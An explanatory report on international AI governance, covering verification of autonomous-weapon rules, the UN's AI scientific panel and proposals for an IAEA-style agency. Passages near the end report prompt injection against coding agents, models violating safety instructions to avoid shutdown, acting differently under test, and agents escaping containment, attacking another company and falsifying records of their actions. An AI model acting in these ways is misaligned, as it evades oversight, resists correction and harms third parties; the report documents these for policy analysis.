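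An inspection also goes out of date as soon as someone changes the code. Mittelsteadt suggested that inspectors keep a hash, a short string of characters computed from the software. Nobody can reconstruct the software from the hash, but changing even one line of code produces a different string. If the hash of drone A's release software matches a year later, the code is the same. If it does not match, the army may have deleted the approval step or fixed a fault, and the inspector has to look again. A match also covers only the drones that the army presents, and an army can keep thousands of small drones in an ordinary warehouse, whereas large data centres are hard to hide.

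Governments may refuse such access even where it would work. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance in an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting the exposure leaves doubts that opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks. With drones, an enemy who learns how the software recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

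The remaining option is to investigate after an incident. Investigators can identify the model from wreckage, and a surviving memory chip may hold the software. Recordings of radio traffic can show whether the drone had a link to its operator when it struck. If it had no link, nobody approved the attack at that moment, though someone may have done so a minute earlier. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that weapons including Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these drones could attack without a data link, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen a target by itself. It is often easier to show that an attack was unlawful, for example because it hit a market, than that a machine decided on it.

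### Whether rules without inspectors are worth having

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which has no inspectorate. Its members submit annual reports, and a network of volunteers and researchers monitors their compliance. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and most countries that once made mines have stopped. Rules on autonomous weapons could also work without anyone detecting violations. Manufacturers would build the approval step into their products if most customers asked for it, and military lawyers could refuse to clear a weapon without it.

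The comparison is weaker for detecting violations. A deminer can dig up a mine and often identify its type and maker. According to a Just Security article, an autonomous weapon is a weapon system with particular capabilities rather than a specific object like a landmine, which is also why the group needed over ten years to agree on a description.

Sceptics reply that rules nobody can check restrain only the armies that choose to obey them. If the enemy jams the link, an army that insists on human approval may lose drones, while one that has secretly removed the requirement can keep attacking. David van Weel, then a NATO official, made the related point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that defending against a swarm of drones requires AI. An army that expects such a swarm will not want to wait for a human to approve each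 shot.

Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, by which verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. An update that an army sends to 50,000 drones overnight would be significant, unlike a change to a single drone, and none of these checks would give warning of it. Mittelsteadt also notes that checks can discourage cheating by making a state unsure whether it will get away with it. Logs and investigations could create that doubt, particularly in a long war where the other side collects the wreckage.

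The sceptics are probably right about any rule that depends on what happened inside the software. Outsiders have a better chance of checking limits on where a weapon operates and what it hits. If states had to declare which of their weapon models can attack autonomously, and could use those models only against tanks, radars and similar objects, pieces of a declared model in a wrecked bus would be evidence of a breach. The ICRC's proposal would restrict targets in this way, but nothing in the December draft would require the declarations.

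Members may also leave a weapons treaty when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave. They had to announce it because an army cannot openly buy and lay mines while its government remains a member. A government could escape a rule on human approval without any announcement, by changing its software.

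## Why the UN set up a scientific panel and not an AI agency

The talks on autonomous weapons cover one military use of AI. For civilian AI, the UN considered an agency modelled on the IAEA but decided instead to set up a panel of 40 experts, who summarise existing research, and a yearly meeting at which governments discuss the results. Neither the panel nor the meeting has the power to carry out inspections. Governments had little wish to pay for a new agency, and the UN's advisers argued that countries first had to agree on the facts.

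### Guterres's suggestion and the advisers' answer

On 12 June 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He pointed out that the loudest warnings about AI came from its own developers. But the Australian broadcaster SBS reported that only member states could create such an agency. Guterres himself could appoint advisers.

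According to the United Nations, the High-level Advisory Body on AI started work on 26 October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, whom Guterres had picked from over 2,000 nominations. Its terms of reference included the functions, form and timing of a possible agency. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisers did "not currently recommend" an agency.

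Their reasons were partly political. They had found little interest among member states in an expensive new organisation, and they looked for steps that the UN could realistically take within a year. They also doubted that the nuclear model would fit AI. They shared the usual objection that companies develop AI and use it across the whole economy, and they expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

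This last argument is stronger for small drones than for frontier models, which developers train in data centres large enough for outsiders to notice. But inspectors also need rules to check compliance with, and in 2024 governments had not agreed on any.

### When an agency might become necessary

The advisers left the question open. Governments might need an agency, they wrote, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, and they named three developments that could mark that point:

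- Developers might be about to build AI systems that nobody could control or contain.
- Someone might deploy systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state.
- AI might show signs of "superintelligence", meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. The advisers saw no such signs in 2024.

An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations. The advisers cited chemical weapons as a precedent for such gradual growth. States first restricted them in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and agreed on a treaty with inspectors only in the 1990s.

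Governments may have less time to respond to AI. The advisers conceded that governments that waited for a threat to appear might act too late. They therefore wanted experts to keep watch, and suggested that the new scientific panel commission research on whether the world needed an agency. The General Assembly later limited the panel to assessing existing research, so no UN body has the specific task of reporting that AI has crossed one of these thresholds.

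### What the General Assembly created

Governments took up two of the seven recommendations almost immediately. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that promised a scientific panel and a dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the terms for both without a vote on 26 August 2025, after another 11 months of negotiation. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that developing countries stressed sovereignty and their full inclusion in AI governance, while the European Union stressed the panel's scientific independence.

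The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), is more modest than the advisers' plan. The advisers wanted an annual report, quarterly digests and additional reports on new risks. They also wanted two dialogue meetings a year, where governments could voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The Assembly provided for one annual report, thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary, and one meeting a year of up to two days. Its list of topics for that meeting does not mention incidents. IAEA members already share similar information about nuclear safety, and governments could have copied the practice without appointing inspectors.

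The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary, but the Dialogue does not make rules. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a training network and an initiative on environmental transparency at the Geneva meeting. The fund and the network revive two more of the advisers' proposals.

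Few of the officials in Geneva that week expected binding rules soon. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, calling agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The US government rejects global AI governance, and China is promoting an organisation of its own.

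### The exclusion of military AI

The panel's mandate excludes military uses, and negotiators tightened the exclusion in successive drafts. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only recalled that the Global Digital Compact concerned the non-military domain. In the next draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. A later draft, dated 17 July 2025, also applied the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that wording.

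The limit appears in the resolution's preamble, which gives the background, rather than among its numbered decisions. The panel might have tried to use this to interpret the limit loosely, but its members read it strictly. Their first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leaves out military AI, autonomous weapons, and any misuse of chemical and biological technology that concerns the military.

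The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, does not cover civilian AI, and the scientific panel does not cover military AI. The UN has thus divided the subject by who uses the technology. The panel could study a case in which criminals used AI to break into a hospital's computers, but it would have to leave the case to the separate talks on military AI if an army had used the same model to do it.

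### Who sits on the panel and what it may do

The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. Governments can nominate people, but members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

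*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the panel. The members, whose terms began in February 2026, come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

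The panel can form working groups, consult outside experts informally and publish its findings without any government's approval, but the resolution gives it no right to demand information from a company or a state. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger and the available remedies but may not tell governments which to choose.

Like UNICRI and UNIDIR, the panel relies on donors. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, supported its first report. The resolution calls for contributions to be made public.

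### What the first assessment found about security

The panel's most concrete security findings concern cyberattacks. In spring 2026, advanced models including Anthropic's Mythos found many unknown flaws in widely used software. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two packets of data. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders benefit if they find a flaw first, but attackers with the same model can search for it too, so the models' developers limited access to selected organisations.

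Attackers can also target AI agents by hiding instructions in documents that the agents will read. In tests on widely used coding agents, such attacks succeeded in up to 84 percent of attempts.

The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that some do not. In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour during an evaluation may be a poor guide to their behaviour afterwards. These findings come close to the first of the advisers' 2024 thresholds, the prospect of AI that nobody can control. However, disobedience in a laboratory does not yet amount to an uncontrollable system in the outside world, and the panel is not allowed to decide whether it justifies creating an agency, because that is a political judgment.

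The panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous organisms, but that the size of the risk remains poorly understood.

The most important finding for anyone considering an inspectorate may be how little outsiders can see of AI companies' safety testing. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. Some have held back models that exceeded a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

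### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel's central warning is about what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. If they act early, they may choose the wrong rules. The panel draws on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a separate assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain.

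According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said at the launch on 1 July that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years, during which the technology moves on. The panel has the same difficulty. It cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The first report's figures ended in May 2026, which Ressa said at the launch already felt like a while ago.

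At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). But a body that only assesses evidence cannot resolve the dilemma, because a better report next year will also be late. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which response. The advisers' three thresholds were a start, but they were loosely worded and no government committed to them.

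### How the panel differs from the IPCC

The usual model for the AI panel is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, but the two work quite differently. The most detailed comparison is the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
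| Authors | More than 700 scientists for the latest full assessment, 234 of them for the part on physical science | 40 members |
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | One year (about three months for the first) |
| Role of governments | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Appoint the members and discuss the finished report |
| Where the findings go | A UN conference that negotiates under a climate treaty | The Global Dialogue, which has no treaty behind it |

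The IPCC's six-year cycle would be too slow for AI, so the panel had to work faster. It saves much of the time by not asking governments to approve its text. This also prevents governments from weakening the text. Their attempts to do so at the IPCC have made its approval sessions increasingly difficult. But governments can dispute the AI panel's findings more easily than a climate summary they have approved line by line.

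Oweke reports that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The richer countries largely prevailed.

The difference in the last row of the table may matter more. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, and later IPCC reports have informed negotiations under that convention. The AI panel reports to a meeting that has neither a treaty to strengthen nor a mandate to write one.

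At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP put a harsher version of this criticism to the co-chairs, saying that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science and it had not worked. Bengio answered that facts and preferences distort each other when people mix them, as in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and that the Dialogue exists to deal with preferences. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it works only if the Dialogue eventually decides something. Global emissions have risen for most of the time since 1992, even with a climate treaty.

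### No access to the laboratories

The AI panel also depends on companies for evidence in a way that climate scientists mostly do not. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's cooperation. Much of the best evidence about a frontier model is held by the company that built it, including internal test results, records of misuse and versions the public has never used. The panel can summarise what companies and outside researchers publish, but it cannot establish whether a company has left out an alarming result.

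Ressa said at the launch that independent evaluators need access to such data, with users' privacy protected. Bengio called for more public money for research outside the companies. When asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test new models before release, both replied that recommendations were not their job.

Oweke counts four members out of 40 whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. These members bring inside knowledge that a university scientist may lack, but they are helping to assess an industry that pays them, a conflict of interest that the disclosure rules reveal but do not remove.

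### Can the panel stay out of politics?

Oweke is also concerned that the resolution says little about how the panel should work, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on how reports are prepared and approved. The AI panel has no equivalent, so a government that dislikes a finding can attack the procedure behind it. Oweke describes UN agencies as competing for mandates and donations, which is why governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative support.

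The co-chairs' prominence could also invite suspicion. Bengio said that both are active in policy debates outside the panel. Scientists are entitled to do this, but a government that disagrees with their politics may use it as a reason to dismiss the report.

The panel's main protection is that members from rival countries signed the same text. According to Ressa, they reached the same conclusions from the same evidence, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so the report is best read as a cautious minimum. Members affirm only its broad findings and need not endorse every point.

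Defenders of the panel argue that shared evidence has to come before shared rules. The advisory body drew this lesson from the IPCC, and Ressa added that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila can all use the report because it prescribes nothing. The history of the IAEA only partly supports this argument, because governments founded that agency without a scientific panel. But after the atomic bombings of Japan, they did not need one to see the danger. For AI, an assessment by experts from many countries is a much less harmful way to reach agreement than a disaster.

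The evidence could have been collected without a UN panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers to it. The UN panel has a wider mandate because an assembly of 193 states appointed its members. This matters most to countries that had no part in earlier AI initiatives, and may make them more willing to accept rules based on the panel's work.

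The General Assembly can revise the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. It could let the panel study military AI or formally ask companies for test results. But an Assembly resolution cannot compel companies to provide them. The governments of the countries where the companies operate would have to pass laws or join a treaty to do that.

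## Proposals for an AI agency on the nuclear model

Companies and academics began proposing an international AI agency in 2023, a year before the UN's advisers decided against one. On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted an international authority to inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Their short post did not explain which states would join or what would happen to one that refused.

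Guterres backed the idea three weeks later. By March 2024, however, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research organisation in Washington, thought the search for a single global body had faded because AI raised too many different problems and world politics had become too difficult. Researchers still worked out what such a body might do. They disagreed most about whether it should inspect companies or only judge the governments that regulate them.

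### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would write minimum safety standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them.

The standards could, for example, require each country to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres. The paper suggests thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Before training a model above the threshold, a company would tell its national regulator which data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The company or outside testers would then assess the risks, and the regulator would control the model's release. Data-centre operators would have to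 turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models.

The organisation would also assess whether a country's laws work in practice. A country that passed a perfect law but gave its regulator no staff would fail the assessment. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, already judges countries against 11 practical outcomes as well as reviewing their laws.

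Trager and colleagues proposed keeping international inspectors away from the leading companies because an inspector who understands a frontier model well enough to judge it may also learn how to build one. American and Chinese officials would each examine their own country's companies. Smaller states without the necessary experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

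In support of this optional service, the paper cites Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections. People might trust a lift less if the sign inside said that the building's owner had checked it. But the comparison also shows a weakness in the design. The United States and China would be the states least likely to use the service, so the rest of the world would have to trust the owners' own checks of the most powerful models.

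Secrecy would also make the standards hard to write. If a company finds a way to cut the computation a model needs from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴, the organisation should lower its threshold, but it can do so only if someone reveals the improvement. The paper suggests that governments brief the organisation's head in private, as intelligence services do at the IAEA, or recommend a standard without explaining it. The authors expect states to withhold some information anyway.

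Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have dealt only with national regulators under this plan. The argument about leaked secrets is still serious, and governments would probably raise it even if no company did.

### The incentive to join

Trager and colleagues took their method of enforcement largely from aviation. ICAO only audits national aviation authorities, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. A country whose airlines want to fly to these markets has a strong reason to meet the standards. ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

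Members would ban imports of any product whose supply chain uses AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. National customs and trade authorities would apply the bans, so members would not need the UN Security Council's permission.

A country would also lose its certificate if it failed to apply the bans. Suppose ten countries have joined, and one wants to keep buying cheap AI services from an uncertified neighbour. Under an ordinary treaty, it could do so quietly, and the other nine would have to agree to punish it. Under this rule, it would fail its next audit and lose access to the other nine markets unless those countries agreed to spare it. The authors concede that if a very large market left, other members might stop enforcing the bans and the stricter version of the agreement could collapse.

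There is some evidence that trade penalties make agreements more effective. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects but those with trade or finance provisions did better.

However, AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A plane has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it came from. A carmaker might use an uncertified model to write a few hundred lines of code, and nothing in the finished car would reveal it. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that governments would need to develop their trade controls further. A ban on buying AI services directly from an uncertified country looks more practical than a ban on every product made using those services.

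### Why the 2023 design leaves out armies

Trager and colleagues excluded military AI from their proposal, though they wanted governments to work on it separately. They argued that private companies were doing most of the advanced work, with American firms investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. They also argued that governments had working models for regulating a civilian industry, while arms control was slow and often failed. They did not want to delay civilian rules until armies agreed to theirs. They hoped the civilian methods would later be useful for military systems, which rely heavily on civilian technology.

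The boundary between civilian and military AI is unclear even in the paper. One passage separates them by how people use the AI, while the formal definition of civilian AI excludes only systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. A company's general-purpose model that an army later buys would therefore be military by use but civilian by the formal definition. The Pentagon's 2026 agreement with OpenAI shows that this is common. Under the formal definition, a regulator could at least require safety tests before the company sold the model. Under either definition, the organisation would have no say over how the army used it.

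### Trager's case for a standard-setter in 2026

Trager (2026) renewed the proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in December. Trager sees little hope that the United States and China will soon accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and presents a standard-setting body as a realistic first step. The body would not require companies to admit international inspectors.

The main precedent this time is FATF. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey list or a black list, and its members require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a risky client may face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to handle dollars, so many banks stop doing business in blacklisted countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and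 about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

Shlomit Wagman, who helped design some of those standards, makes a similar argument in Fortune (2026). Wagman calls the system far from perfect but says it changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of ratification. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also recommends the FATF precedent to the G7, on the grounds that the industry's AI standards would need comparable enforcement.

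The body Trager proposes might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. It could also require outside safety evaluations and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision and in a way that people can stop. It could revise its rules quickly, as FATF did when it adopted standards on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The body could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents just by reading American laws and executive orders.

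Reading the law shows that a rule exists, but not whether companies obey it. To check compliance, Trager would collect data from firms that rent out computing power and make agreements with leading developers to share information. This information would be useful, but it would still come from the companies being checked.

The penalties are also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Trager points out that the Netherlands could withhold its chipmaking machines, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips, while Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials. Most of these suppliers depend on American protection and would be very reluctant to cut off the United States. China already faces restrictions on advanced chips, so threatening further restrictions would add little pressure, though offering to resume sales might be attractive. Trager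 expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do.

Trager believes that governments could set up the body within months. The 2023 paper proposed a similarly optimistic timeline, in which governments would agree on an organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first such summit that November and other countries have held more since, but no certifying organisation has followed. A body can start without a treaty, as FATF did. However, FATF had the backing of the United States and France from the beginning, whereas the US government currently rejects global governance of AI.

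### An agency that would eventually inspect data centres

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, stayed closer to the nuclear model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would examine companies and data centres as well as governments. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, monitor compliance and help its members benefit from the technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the work.

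The agency would gain its powers gradually. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share the results, and governments would turn the best testing methods into common standards at AI summits. The agency would then begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and whether independent tests supported the claims in them. Later it could monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what a company is computing, and in the final stage it would visit data centres.

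Even then, inspectors would visit only the largest sites, where they would check randomly chosen chips or racks of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. Belfield limits the visits this way to protect trade secrets, noting that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

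Belfield's paper names no event that would trigger an extra inspection. The closest provision is a national rule that developers must notify their government before a training run above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the example threshold in the 2023 design. The government should stop any run that takes place without notice. But if an engineer reported a hidden data centre to the agency, it would have no agreed next step. In a similar case, the IAEA could ask for a special inspection, and a member of the OPCW could demand a challenge inspection. The agency's random checks would cover only known sites, so its founders would have to add a procedure for investigating suspected hidden ones.

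Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement 13 years after its founding. That delay was tolerable for an industry that builds power stations, but AI changes faster. The UN's scientific panel found it hard to keep a report on AI current for a few months. A new agency would therefore probably need powers to visit data centres much earlier than Belfield's comparison suggests.

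### Chips in exchange for compliance

Belfield's agency would have little leverage by itself, so the paper pairs it with a Secure Chips Agreement, or "NPT for AI". The NPT limits the nuclear material and equipment that can be exported to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Under the chips agreement, members would refuse to sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by correcting the problem.

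Belfield thinks this threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier. Chips also have few suppliers, with one to three companies dominating many stages of production, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use nuclear goods under export controls. A basic register of chips could begin with reports from only six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Only about one chip in 400,000 would be advanced enough to be covered, so the agreement would not affect ordinary phones and laptops.

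The likely members are the United States and its allies. Belfield would prefer a forum that included every leading AI state, but thinks China is unlikely to join because of general hostility, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls do not. Belfield admits that the agreement would also encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, and might offend large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

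The chips agreement would be fairer than the NPT in one respect. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, while every member of the chips agreement, including the United States, would have to follow the same safety standards. Countries outside the agreement might not find this very reassuring, because they would have had no part in writing the standards used to decide whether they could buy chips.

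Belfield's proposal is much less clear about military systems. He borrows the IAEA's mandate but changes its second half. Under its statute, the IAEA must try to ensure that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield's agency would try to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner". An army could satisfy that wording with a well-tested, well-guarded system for choosing targets. Belfield neither exempts military data centres from inspection nor states that inspectors may enter them.

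This omission matters more because Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together. The project would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, with the US government making the final decisions and its security services guarding the data centres. The international agency could oversee it, and the partners could reassure rivals by showing them edited test results. China would still have little reason to trust the results of an American-led project with obvious military value, inspected by an agency of American allies, unless its own experts could check them.

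### Testing models for everyone else

A former UN official made a more modest proposal in July 2026. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. Britain and the United States have institutes that test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not get the same assurance.

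The UN would start with a small evaluation unit, set up under its UN80 reforms with help from the UN International Computing Centre, which provides technical services to UN bodies. Companies would be invited to extend their British and American agreements to the unit. Accascina thinks companies would benefit because countries that don't trust the British or American governments would take a UN test seriously, and it could save companies from making a separate deal with each government.

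Accascina's count is slightly unfair, since Canada, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have joined Britain and the United States in a network of AI safety institutes. Most countries still have no such institute. If a small state's health ministry wants to use a frontier model, it has to rely on the developer's own tests or on whatever foreign institutes publish. A UN report on how well the model performs in the country's languages and how easily criminals can misuse it would be a real improvement.

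But the unit would have no right to see anything. A company could refuse or offer a weaker version of its model, and its home government could forbid cooperation. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving early access to models to the AI Security Institute of Britain, a close American ally, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A UN unit that also served China, Russia and Iran would be easier to shut out. The unit could begin with models that are already public, without needing permission, but it could not then give a warning before release.

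### How well the nuclear comparison holds

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), written for the British research institute Chatham House, is the best-known case against the comparison. Afina and Lewis argued that no hard scientific evidence showed a danger from AI comparable to nuclear war, and that talk of catastrophe distracted people from harms already happening, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries. They also objected that inspectors could not contain software as they contain uranium. They preferred staged approval of AI products, similar to American drug regulation, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN has since created a similar scientific panel for AI.

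Belfield answers that the main governments already agree to a remarkable extent that frontier AI could threaten national security. They don't yet agree on how large the threat is, but tests of new models will provide evidence. This reply is only partly convincing, because two governments can both regard AI as a security matter and each conclude that it must build AI faster than the other. The founders of the IAEA shared a more specific interest in stopping additional countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues noted in 2023 that the permanent members of the Security Council have no equally clear common interest in AI.

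Other critics say that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it very successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Afina and Lewis agree, calling its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the 1980s, though they wrote this two years before inspectors had to leave Iran. The agency's worst difficulties have come after it reported a violation, when the Security Council could not agree on a response. Belfield's chips agreement would avoid that problem if the suppliers stayed united, because they could stop sales without a Council vote.

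Many of the works in Hatz's review do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. They draw warnings from nuclear history, borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states, or show that governments once seriously considered very ambitious plans. The review probably overstates how useful researchers find the comparison, because it included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, and people who thought the comparison worthless had less reason to write such works.

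One of the warnings in the review applies to Belfield's plan. After the Second World War, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China would see an agency of American allies that controls the supply of chips much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The agency could still restrain countries that need those chips, but it would be a poor way to reach an agreement with China.

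### What the events of 2026 change

The objection that AI risks are hypothetical has become harder to defend. According to Trager, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environments in spring 2026, found one another and took over part of the company's infrastructure. They planned an attack on Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, then broke in and stole private information. No human had told them to do this, and they found a way to falsify the records of their actions. Trager adds that Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have also discovered their agents breaking into computer systems.

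Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, attributes these incidents mainly to engineering failures. An engineering failure that lets software attack another company is a good reason for safety standards, even though these incidents do not show that AI threatens human survival.

The incidents also expose gaps in the agency designs. The agents escaped inside their developer's own systems, so a test just before public release would have come too late. Counting the data centre's chips would not have revealed the escape either. On 13 October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries proposed an international body with the more specific job of setting containment standards and keeping a register of serious incidents. They want developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. If agents can falsify records, the overseers will also need logs that the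 agents cannot reach.

Political support for an agency has grown since these events. On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Kenya, urged UN members to consider creating a body that would write safety standards, make it possible to check compliance and convene governments if AI passed agreed thresholds. Guterres welcomed the statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement did not specify the thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman, who helped start the discussion in 2023, was due to brief the Security Council that week. By then the heads of several leading companies supported slowing development until safety work could catch up, though most had offered few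 details.

Meanwhile, the United States has built its own access system. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, Accascina reports, the department allowed roughly 100 American institutions to access the model.

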